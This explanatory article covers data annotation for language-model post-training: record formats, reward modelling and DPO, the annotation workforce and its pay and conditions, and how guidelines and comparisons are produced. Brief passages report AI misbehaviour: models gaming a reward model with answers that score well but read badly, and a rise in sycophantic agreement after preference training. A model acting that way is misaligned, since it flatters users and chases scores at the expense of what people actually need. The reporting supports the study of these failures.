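# Data annotation for language-model post-training

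## Post-training and the data it needs

Data annotation for language-model post-training means producing the examples, judgements and grading criteria that developers use to shape how a language model answers. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its training has two phases. During pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens from all over the internet. Nobody has to label this text, because the text itself contains the correct next token for each prediction. Post-training is all later training, and it depends on data that people or other models make for the purpose.

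A model that has only been pre-trained makes a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model asked "What is the capital of France?" After pre-training alone, it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if writing a list of questions. After post-training, it answers that the capital is Paris.

### One prompt in five forms

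Suppose a tenant pastes in this lease clause: "Either party may terminate this lease on sixty days' written notice expiring on the last day of a calendar month." The tenant asks for a version in plain words and asks when the lease can end if notice is sent on 10 March. Sixty days from 10 March is 9 May, but the notice must expire at the end of a month, so the earliest date is 31 May. Here are two possible answers.

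- **Answer A:** "You or your landlord can end the lease by giving at least 60 days' notice in writing, but the notice has to run out on the last day of a month. Sixty days from 10 March is 9 May, so the lease can end on 31 May at the earliest."
- **Answer B:** "You have to give 60 days' written notice, so if you write on 10 March you can leave on 9 May."

The same prompt can enter post-training as any of five kinds of record.

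| Form | The record for the lease prompt |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | The prompt, paired with answer A as the text to imitate |
| Comparison | A is better than B (optionally: much better) |
| Rating | A: 6 out of 7. B: 2 out of 7 |
| Rubric | Gives 31 May, 4 points; explains the month-end rule, 2; says notice must be in writing, 2; avoids jargon, 1; invents rights the clause does not mention, −2 |
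| Pass/fail check | Pass if the date given is 31 May. A passes, B fails |

Of these, the demonstration contains the most information, because it is a whole good answer, with its tone, length and order of points. But it includes no bad answer to avoid, and it doesn't show that the date matters more than the choice of "has to" over "must".

People find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so comparing answers takes an annotator less effort. But a comparison records little more than the order of the answers, so a reader cannot tell whether answer A won because of the date it gave or merely because of its length. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the best of the candidates, and that sometimes all of them are wrong.

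Ratings can capture that last case because they place each answer on a fixed scale. Annotators for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later post-training, rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, such as whether an answer respected the constraints in the prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). But one annotator's 5 may be another's 3, and a rating alone doesn't include the annotator's reasons. Developers often turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one, which discards the scale.

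A rubric does record reasons. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the total as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Answer A earns all 9 points, and Answer B earns 3 for mentioning writing and avoiding jargon. An answer that explained the month-end rule properly but miscounted the days could still earn 5. A rubric omits whatever its author failed to think of, and people can disagree about how to apply its wording, such as whether "terminate" counts as jargon.

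The pass/fail check is easy to run and leaves little room for dispute, but it covers only one part of the request. A reply of only "31 May" would pass without explaining the clause. So would an answer that misread sixty days as two months, because both give the same date here.

### How a model learns from each form

Current recipes typically draw on three kinds of training, which *WildTrace* (2026) lists as supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

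Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate demonstrations. The model still predicts the next token, as in pre-training, but developers score only its predictions of the answer, not of the prompt. Training on answer A makes each of its tokens a little more probable after that prompt. The date is one or two of about fifty tokens, so a model can imitate the demonstration fairly well and still get the date wrong.

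Comparisons need a different method, because they rank answers without supplying one to copy. The usual approach goes through a reward model. Developers take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, a score for any answer to any prompt. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the most common is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

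Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, a prediction that annotators will prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of two gives 88%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

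Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that an annotator perceives each answer's true score plus some random noise, independent from one answer to the next. All the answers to a prompt then lie on one scale, so preferences cannot be circular. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. People choosing among a terse answer, a thorough one and a friendly one may not follow this pattern. Lambert treats the formula as a useful approximation that often works well in practice, which seems reasonable.

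Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. At a gap of one, the model predicts that A will win with probability 0.73. Each record in which A won pushes the gap wider with a force of one minus that probability, or 0.27, and each record in which B won pushes it back with a force of 0.73. The pushes cancel when A won in 73 of every 100 records. Real reward models are far from perfect at predicting preferences, even those of the annotators whose choices they were trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted about 72% of the preferences of annotators in the training groups and about 70% of those in the group left out.

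The reward model then stands in for the annotators during reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score only approximates what people want, and a model trained on it alone tends to find answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

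Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model. It calculates an answer's score from the language model itself, as a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability when training began. Developers put those scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the comparisons directly. With β at 0.1, raising the log-probability of A by 5 and lowering that of B by 5 produces a gap of one, which again gives a 73% probability that A is preferred. DPO is simpler and cheaper, but in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of pairs and gives each the same weight, so "much better" counts for no more than "slightly better". It also guarantees only that the gap between the two scores widens. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers can fall, with the rejected one falling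 further.

When an answer can be checked, reinforcement learning can work without preference data. A verifier (a test, program or model that accepts or rejects an answer) supplies the reward. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model on rewards for correct answers and proper format, without first training it on demonstrations. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Most requests have no answer key, and rubrics are an attempt to extend the method to them, usually with a language model judging each criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

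### From InstructGPT to current recipes

InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, the last without human labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that this was enough for annotators to prefer a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took under 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3, according to figures collected by Türkoğlu.

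Later recipes use far more data and more stages. Tülu 3, a 2024 open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million demonstrations, most of them written by models, then about a million comparisons, then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek's R1 alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models, in areas such as coding or mathematics, and merging their skills into one model. Lambert reports nine such specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4.

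Researchers disagree about how much this data can teach a model. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, that post-training mainly teaches it which style to use, and that a small set of examples should therefore be enough. Lambert accepts that a few thousand demonstrations can change a model substantially, but argues that such gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. He also argues that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise scores across a range of reasoning tests. One of the Allen Institute's small models went from an average of 35 to 48 on popular benchmarks when only the post-training changed. The view that post-training mainly teaches style fits the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits models that reason at length or work as agents.

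### Where the data comes from and what it is for

The same kinds of record are used to train a model and to evaluate it, but evaluation data must stay out of training. Ouyang and colleagues divided their prompts by customer, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training set also appeared in the test set. Keeping the two apart is harder with public datasets. When the Tülu 3 team searched for shared runs of text, they found questions from the MATH benchmark in one popular training collection and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, in another. Evaluation also relies on annotators' comparisons. A standard measure after preference training is the win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. If the annotators who supply the training data also do the judging, a model that learns their shared tastes will appear to have improved. InstructGPT's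 developers hired a second set of annotators partly to test for this.

The prompt, the answer and the label in a record can each come from a person or a model. A lawyer who writes answer A from scratch produces human data. If the lawyer corrects a model's draft, the result is model-assisted. If one model invents the clause and the question, another writes the answers and a third picks the winner, the record is fully synthetic. Mixtures are normal and have been since the early days of post-training. A typical InstructGPT comparison combined a customer's prompt with answers from a model and a label from a person. Much of the move towards synthetic data is due to cost. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* that the price of careful manual annotation is growing rapidly, while simply adding more data brings diminishing returns.

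Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote, as it would imitate a human demonstration. In a more informative version, it also learns the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. After "the lease can end on 31", a text shows only that "May" came next, whereas the teacher's probabilities might give "May" 95%, "March" 3% and the rest to other words. The student thus learns the teacher's uncertainty as well as its answers, but it also learns the teacher's mistakes.

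### What a label is worth

All these methods raise the questions of how much a label is worth and how its errors affect a model trained on it. An example using the Bradley–Terry model shows why these questions are hard. Suppose 73 of 100 records favour answer A. Perhaps 73% of annotators prefer A, or perhaps all of them do and 27 clicked on the wrong box. In either case, the reward model learns a gap of about one between the two answers' scores. Random errors like these are less harmful because they shrink the gap but leave A ahead. If annotators habitually favour longer answers, the errors consistently favour length, and collecting more records reinforces the bias.

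Opinions differ on how much of this carries over to the finished model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, while Lambert warns that biases in comparisons pass easily to the final model. Both could be right if scattered errors cancel out and consistent ones do not. Benchmark gains are unreliable evidence on this question, because some models have improved on benchmarks after reinforcement learning on random rewards. Lambert thinks this should happen only if their earlier training had already included material close to the test.

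Whether a label counts as an error depends on whose judgement it is supposed to express. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the developer's own judgement to new cases, giving evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, and exercising some authority of their own as representatives of the public. For example, an annotator might prefer a short answer to the lease question although the developer's guidelines ask for a full one. That preference is a mistake if the annotator is standing in for the developer, but valid if the annotator is representing the public.

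## Who the annotators are

An annotator is a person who writes, compares, rates or checks training data. Annotators include a lawyer who spends an afternoon on a rubric about lease law and a ChatGPT user who clicks a thumbs-down. They differ in what they know, what they earn and how much instruction a developer can give them, so two annotators could label the same question about lease law quite differently.

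### Five kinds of annotator

Crowd workers take small tasks from an open marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, usually at a fixed price per task. The developer rarely speaks to them and may know only their country and their record on earlier tasks. A crowd worker comparing the two lease answers would see that the dates differ, but might not work out which is right.

Managed contractors stay on a project for weeks or months and follow written guidelines, and reviewers check their work. Many of the people who rate ChatGPT's answers work this way. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document according to which more than ten thousand contractors work on some of OpenAI's projects. Some of these contractors review the others' work.

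Credentialed experts are usually contractors too, but vendors recruit them for a degree, a licence or years of experience in a job. A housing lawyer comparing two answers about a lease might notice that neither considers a statute that overrides the notice clause.

Company staff write the guidelines and settle hard cases. In academic work, researchers sometimes do all the labelling themselves. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used twelve people, from master's students to professors, to get reliable labels for 72 annotation tasks described in 41 natural language processing (NLP) papers. It estimated the staff time at €6,300, or nearly €90 a task, which few projects could afford for a hundred thousand records.

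Ordinary users give feedback when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies. They are unpaid and ask real questions, but they have no guidelines, and those who click may not be representative of all users. Users also supply prompts for paid annotators. Cox (2026) used leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to show that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some of which include sensitive personal information. Cox later put the number of contractors in the hundreds. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, checking among other things that the model doesn't flatter the user or present itself as human.

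### The early workforce

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, after a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed them, and of the 19 who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. The developers acknowledged that such a group could not represent everyone who would use the model. The group was also small enough for one person's tastes to affect the data, since 33,000 comparison prompts spread over 40 people come to more than 800 each. Anthropic relied on crowd workers in the United States to train its first assistant models that same year.

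Other work went to places where wages were much lower. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that workers in Kenya read and labelled disturbing text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid a take-home wage of about $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. The pay figures are solid because Perrigo had payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents. The evidence on the psychological effects is thinner because it rests on interviews with four employees, one of whom described recurring visions after reading an account of sexual abuse.

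The companies disputed parts of this. According to LADbible, OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support. Sama said it had offered counselling. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in 2022, earlier than planned.

### The move to experts

The limits of generalists' ratings became a commercial problem in about 2025. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers for The Verge, traced the problem to chatbots that had learned to sound clever but were still too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertising campaign, so developers began paying professionals to write down in detail what good work in their field looks like.

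Annotators are now sought from a wide range of fields. Dzieza found listings for chefs, private investigators, police sergeants, wildlife-conservation scientists and rental-counter clerks, and one for experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a report in the Guardian that thousands of people check the answers of Google's models in fields including medicine, architecture and astrophysics. They work for Google's contractors, which have included Accenture and Appen.

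Most developers hire annotators through vendors. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as vendors that offer to find professionals and supply them to AI companies by the hour, and compares this pitch to Uber's. Mercor, founded in 2023, began as a jobs platform that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. When AI developers kept asking for people who could produce training data, it switched to supplying them. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, also added a programme that places its users in annotation work.

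Investors value these firms in the billions of dollars. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports valuations of $25 billion for Surge in 2025, $10 billion for Mercor, and $2.2 billion for Turing, the last figure coming from the data company PitchBook. By November 2026, Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

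A vendor can also lose business because of who owns it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Scale's customers included Meta's competitors, who had reason to worry about showing Meta what their models could not yet do. Google and OpenAI soon moved work elsewhere.

Vendors' workforce figures need careful reading because they may include many people who are not currently working. Foody writes of "more than five million experts in our network" who are getting paid to train models. But The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a day, and Dzieza reports that the company gives a similar weekly number. If both figures are right, fewer than one in a hundred people in the network are working at any given time, and the five million are better understood as a recruitment pool.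 The same caution probably applies to Scale's claim to more than 700,000 graduates and holders of higher degrees, and to Surge, which advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians without saying how many work there or how often.

### What the work pays

The best advertised rates are far above anything Sama paid. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, two hundred times the top of the Kenyan range. A playwright told Dzieza of earning $10,000 a month. Much of the work pays less. The copywriting jobs that drew one former journalist to Mercor started at $45 an hour. About 5,000 people tagged the contents of Instagram videos on a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour.

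Average pay is more informative here than advertised rates. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to the Star. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $133 each. A lawyer on $400 an hour would earn that in 20 minutes, while someone on $21 an hour would need more than six hours. We can't tell from the average how many people are paid near the top or bottom of that range, but it rules out $400 an hour for a full day's work as typical. Over a year, the payments would total about $1.5 billion.

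Rates can also fall while the work stays the same. In November 2025 Mercor ended the Instagram project early and invited the workers to a new one called Nova, which they said was the same job at $16 an hour, 24% less than before. That was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not recruit in those states, but that people there who were already on the project could continue at the lower rate if they wished. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to at Mercor said that tasks tended to get harder, deadlines shorter and pay lower as a project went on.

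### Working conditions

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and artists, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who annotate in their spare time. Some of them need the money because of AI. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist, had moved into content marketing and found that AI had automated much of it. Futurism quotes Katie Williams, a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor and joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job.

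Katya's first interview was on camera with an AI called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, provided she passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. She joined hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists for an unnamed client. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She has since applied for dozens of other projects and been accepted for three.

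The monitoring software, called Insightful, recorded what annotators did on their computers and timed it to the second. Mercor could deduct time that the software classified as unproductive. Vendors say they need such tools to count hours accurately and to catch people who secretly use a chatbot to do the work. But the software gave annotators a reason to hide how long a task took. Chris, a television writer who feared dismissal for missing the target time, switched the software off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target.

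Managers refer to the customer only as "the client", projects have codenames, and contracts forbid annotators to describe their work in more than general terms. One obvious reason for this secrecy is that competitors could infer from a large order for chemistry data that the customer's model is weak in chemistry. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that another reason is to stop annotators from using their experience to ask for better pay, which they cannot do if they cannot prove what they have worked on.

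The sudden stops have a similar cause. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. Once a batch is ready, work stops while the developer trains on it and looks at the results. The developer may then want more data, only organic chemistry, or nothing. A senior employee of one data company said that developers tell vendors little, and that vendors in turn tell contractors little. Idle contractors cost a vendor nothing, so vendors have an incentive to recruit more than they need and keep them ready. Katya described colleagues stopping whatever they were doing to claim new tasks before they ran out.

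Courts are now considering whether these annotators are really independent contractors. If they are, vendors owe them no overtime, paid leave, health cover or unemployment benefit. Workers brought three class actions against Mercor within six months, arguing that a company that exerts "extraordinary control" over people must treat them as employees. Surge and Scale have faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that project work can be extended, paused or ended at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

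It's hard to know how typical the complaints are, because reporters rely on people who are willing to talk, and dissatisfied people may be more willing. Most of Dzieza's examples concern Mercor, a fast-growing company, and even there, people who joined early remembered good treatment, better pay than elsewhere and supervisors who answered questions. But Hagberg's reply defends the instability as the nature of the work rather than denying it. Work is also unstable on Surge's platform, where workers may learn that they have lost their job only when they log in and find no tasks.

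Working conditions can affect the data as well as the annotators. One annotator, whose job was to write requests that a model would fail, saw the target time for each task drop from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes tried to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. This is a single anonymous account, and the contractor doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating answers.

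### What developers and researchers disclose

Developers usually publish little about the people who annotated data for a particular model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) used ten questions to review the public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. One question was how the developers hired, selected and prepared their annotators. Developers were mostly open about the form of the task, such as whether people compared answers or edited them, but gave limited detail on how they chose and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might have influenced the data.

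Chalkidis also found that recent documents disclose less about human feedback than earlier ones, and worries that this hides the labour behind the models. OpenAI's account of its 40 contractors, which includes their nationalities and ages, is more informative than much of what came later, although the workforce is now much larger. The survey covers only what companies chose to publish, so it cannot show whether they privately keep good records of their annotators.

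Academic researchers disclose more, but unevenly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at major NLP conferences and in one journal. They tested six language models against their own hand-made labels, then used the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks. The model agreed with the final human labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two of the researchers agreed with each other before discussion (79.2%).

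| Detail | Share of the 2,667 tasks for which papers gave it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' level of expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Guidelines, in enough detail to repeat the work | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training for the task | 18.7% |

Papers usually reported where the annotators came from and how much they labelled, but reported whether anyone had trained them for only about 500 of the tasks. Papers often left out pay and demographics too. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that researchers may not mention everything they did, such as training annotators carefully. However, they found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which may favour authors who take annotation seriously, so the true rates could be lower.

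Papers that built datasets gave much more detail than those that used annotators to judge a model's output. This is awkward because a claim that one model beats another often depends entirely on such judgements. The main NLP conferences adopted a reporting checklist in 2022, but it doesn't seem to have had much effect. Reporting was already improving before then, and it improved more slowly afterwards. The researchers suggest that the checklist may have listed practices that were already spreading.

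### Why the mix of people matters

Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier studies in which annotators' demographic background influenced what they judged offensive, and their social and political attitudes affected what they labelled as sexist. A reward model is normally trained without information about who made each comparison, so it learns something close to the average preference of the annotator pool, and who is in that pool depends on recruitment.

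Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer a full explanation of a lease clause or a two-line answer. Lawyers choose the full version 80% of the time, and tenants choose it 30% of the time. If lawyers supply 70% of the comparisons and tenants the rest, the full version wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this puts its score about 0.6 above that of the short one. If tenants supply 70%, the full version wins only 45%, and its score is about 0.2 below. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model towards short answers, even though neither group's preferences had changed. The right mix depends on whose views should count.

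The calculation counts comparisons rather than people, so if ten fast annotators in a pool of a hundred complete half the tasks, they have as much influence as the other ninety combined. A system where workers race for tasks therefore gives extra weight to people who are quick and always available. They may be good annotators, but a list of the people hired won't show a developer how much each of them contributed to the data.

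Experts are useful for checking whether an answer is correct. If an answer to a tenant gives the date 31 May, a careful lawyer's label is better evidence of whether that date is right than a majority vote among people who haven't counted the days. But the lawyer's preference for a full explanation is partly a professional habit, and it enters the training data along with the legal knowledge. A developer can try to separate the two by asking the lawyer about accuracy and tenants about clarity.

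The mix of annotators also changes as models improve. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had steady work for a year writing rubrics for questions that a model would get wrong. By late 2025 the models could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or Indigenous language, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. His colleagues had the same experience, and the project ended. When he looked for another project, the listings were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

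## How demonstrations, comparisons and rubrics are produced

Suppose testers find that a model keeps miscounting notice periods in leases, as answer B did, and its developer orders 1,000 comparisons to address this. The people running the project then have to choose prompts, write guidelines, try them out, collect labels, review them and deliver the file. Chalkidis outlines a similar sequence and notes that a team may revise its decisions once the first labels come in.

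### Choosing the prompts

When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, it had few suitable prompts from real users because people rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked annotators to write the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some combined an instruction with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. Customers' own prompts later made up most of the data. The team took no more than 200 from any one customer, removed near-duplicates and filtered out personal information.

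Developers can now take prompts from public logs of chatbot conversations. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used two such collections for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Their dataset, released by the chip company NVIDIA, contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. But logs become outdated. One of the collections dates from before April 2023, and the team suspects that its non-English questions are easier because users expected little of chatbots at the time.

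A log may contain only a few dozen questions about leases. A template can supply more: "My lease requires [number] days' notice ending on [rule]. If I write on [date], when can I leave?" Five notice periods, four rules and ten dates make 200 prompts, and a short program can calculate the right answer to each. But all 200 are worded almost identically, and real tenants tend to paste in a whole clause and leave out the date.

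Annotators can also write the prompts themselves. Meta asked the annotators for Llama 2, its 2023 model, to write a prompt and then judge two answers to it. This takes longer, but it produces new prompts and lets the developer steer annotators towards a topic. Chalkidis found that developers rarely explain how they choose prompts, although the choice determines which situations the data covers.

### Writing the guidelines

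Guidelines for the lease job would have to specify whether a correct date outweighs a clear explanation, whether a good answer should suggest seeing a lawyer, and what annotators should do when both answers are wrong. Each of these is a decision about how the model should behave.

HelpSteer3's guidelines begin with the prompts annotators had to skip, including requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever the user's purpose. The lease question might well fall under this rule, in which case the dataset would contain nothing about how to answer it. For the remaining prompts, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness. They also ticked boxes for particular faults, including unwarranted refusal, which required them to judge which refusals are warranted.

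The order of priorities matters most when good qualities conflict. While collecting InstructGPT's training labels, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and postponed the hard question of when a model should refuse. For the final evaluation it reversed the order, because it cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. The evaluation guidelines still let a much more helpful answer beat a slightly more truthful or harmless one, except in high-stakes areas such as legal advice. A lively answer about a lease with one invented detail should therefore lose to a duller, accurate one under the evaluation rules, but could have won under the training rules.

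Developers can also overrule annotators after they have labeled the data. In its safety comparisons for Llama 2, Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. The remaining data therefore could not be used to measure how often that belief was wrong.

The wording of a question affects whose values an annotator applies. According to Coyne, an annotator asked "Which best fits company policy?" applies the developer's view, one asked whether most people would find an answer offensive reports public opinion, and one asked whether the system should be able to produce the answer has a say in the decision. Developers rarely discuss this choice openly. Chalkidis found that all the developers surveyed aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely stated which aim should take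 priority when they conflicted, and it was often unclear who had chosen the aims.

Some teams deliberately let annotators decide how to weigh different qualities. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared long research reports, considering four qualities. The guidelines set no weights, so that the data would capture how people trade one quality against another. This keeps the developer's own weighting out of the data, but makes the result depend more on who the annotators are.

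### The pilot round

A pilot is a small first round that shows who can do the work and whether the guidelines make sense. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* used a calibration step to make sure annotators understood four qualities in the same way, without requiring them to have the same preferences. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), researchers gave a trial task to four candidate teams for one job and five for another, then hired the most accurate team for each.

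Meta's tests for Llama 2 annotators were stricter about preferences. One of the four tests had 31 questions in which candidates graded and ranked answers, and they had to match the preferences of Meta's own staff on more than 26. This is sensible if annotators are supposed to apply the developer's judgement, but it also screens out people who would have disagreed with it later.

Early labeling can also expose a bad question. OpenAI first asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

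### Demonstrations

An annotator can write a demonstration from scratch or correct a model's draft. Suppose a lawyer on $50 an hour needs 20 minutes to write an answer to a question about a lease and eight minutes to fix a draft. A thousand demonstrations would then cost about $16,700 written from scratch and $6,700 edited. However, an edited answer keeps much of the draft's structure and tone. A tired editor may also polish a sentence that gives a deadline without recounting the days. Writing from scratch is worth the extra money when models do the task badly or when the developer wants a style that its model doesn't already have.

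Llama 2 shows how quickly annotators' advantage over the model can disappear. Meta set aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources because a smaller number of carefully written ones worked better, and it stopped collecting these at 27,540. Its researchers then examined 180 examples and found, to their surprise, that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so they moved more of the annotation effort to comparisons.

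### Comparisons

For a comparison, the developer first needs two answers that differ in a useful way. For Llama 2, Meta drew each pair from two versions of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At a low temperature, a model tends to write nearly the same answer twice. Each pair in HelpSteer3 comes from two different models in a pool of 17.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, relies on the idea that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs rank an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters above one from a model with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and 10,000 more cover longer conversations. Ranking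 by model size costs almost nothing, but nobody checks how else the two answers differ. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with users to please them) more than doubled after training on these comparisons. A version trained only on the strong-against-weak pairs was more sycophantic than one trained only on the judged pairs.

**Strength.** A plain choice between two answers is quickest. Meta also asked whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. These grades contained real information: Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted about 81% of the choices marked "significantly better" in its own test set, but only 55% of those marked "negligibly better", which is little better than a coin toss. Meta built the grade into training by adding a margin m to the quantity that training reduces:

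loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − m))))

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. If the margin m is 1, a gap of two between the scores counts as a gap of one, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Meta found that this could improve accuracy, especially on pairs whose answers differed clearly.

HelpSteer3 annotators rate their preference between two answers on a scale with three strengths in each direction, from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Scale AI's annotators often chose −2 or 2, while those from Translated, another vendor, gave more hedged judgements. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier. A developer can't assume that annotators from different vendors mean the same strength of preference by "much better".

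InstructGPT's developers encouraged annotators to mark similar answers as tied, then dropped the ties when training the reward model. HelpSteer3 doesn't allow ties, although annotators can mark neither answer as valid. A tie records that the gap between two answers is small. Forcing a choice guarantees a usable label, but when the answers are equally good, that label may reflect little more than which one the annotator read first.

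InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so annotators produced many comparisons for the amount they read. But many of these comparisons share an answer. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fit the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together in training solved the problem.

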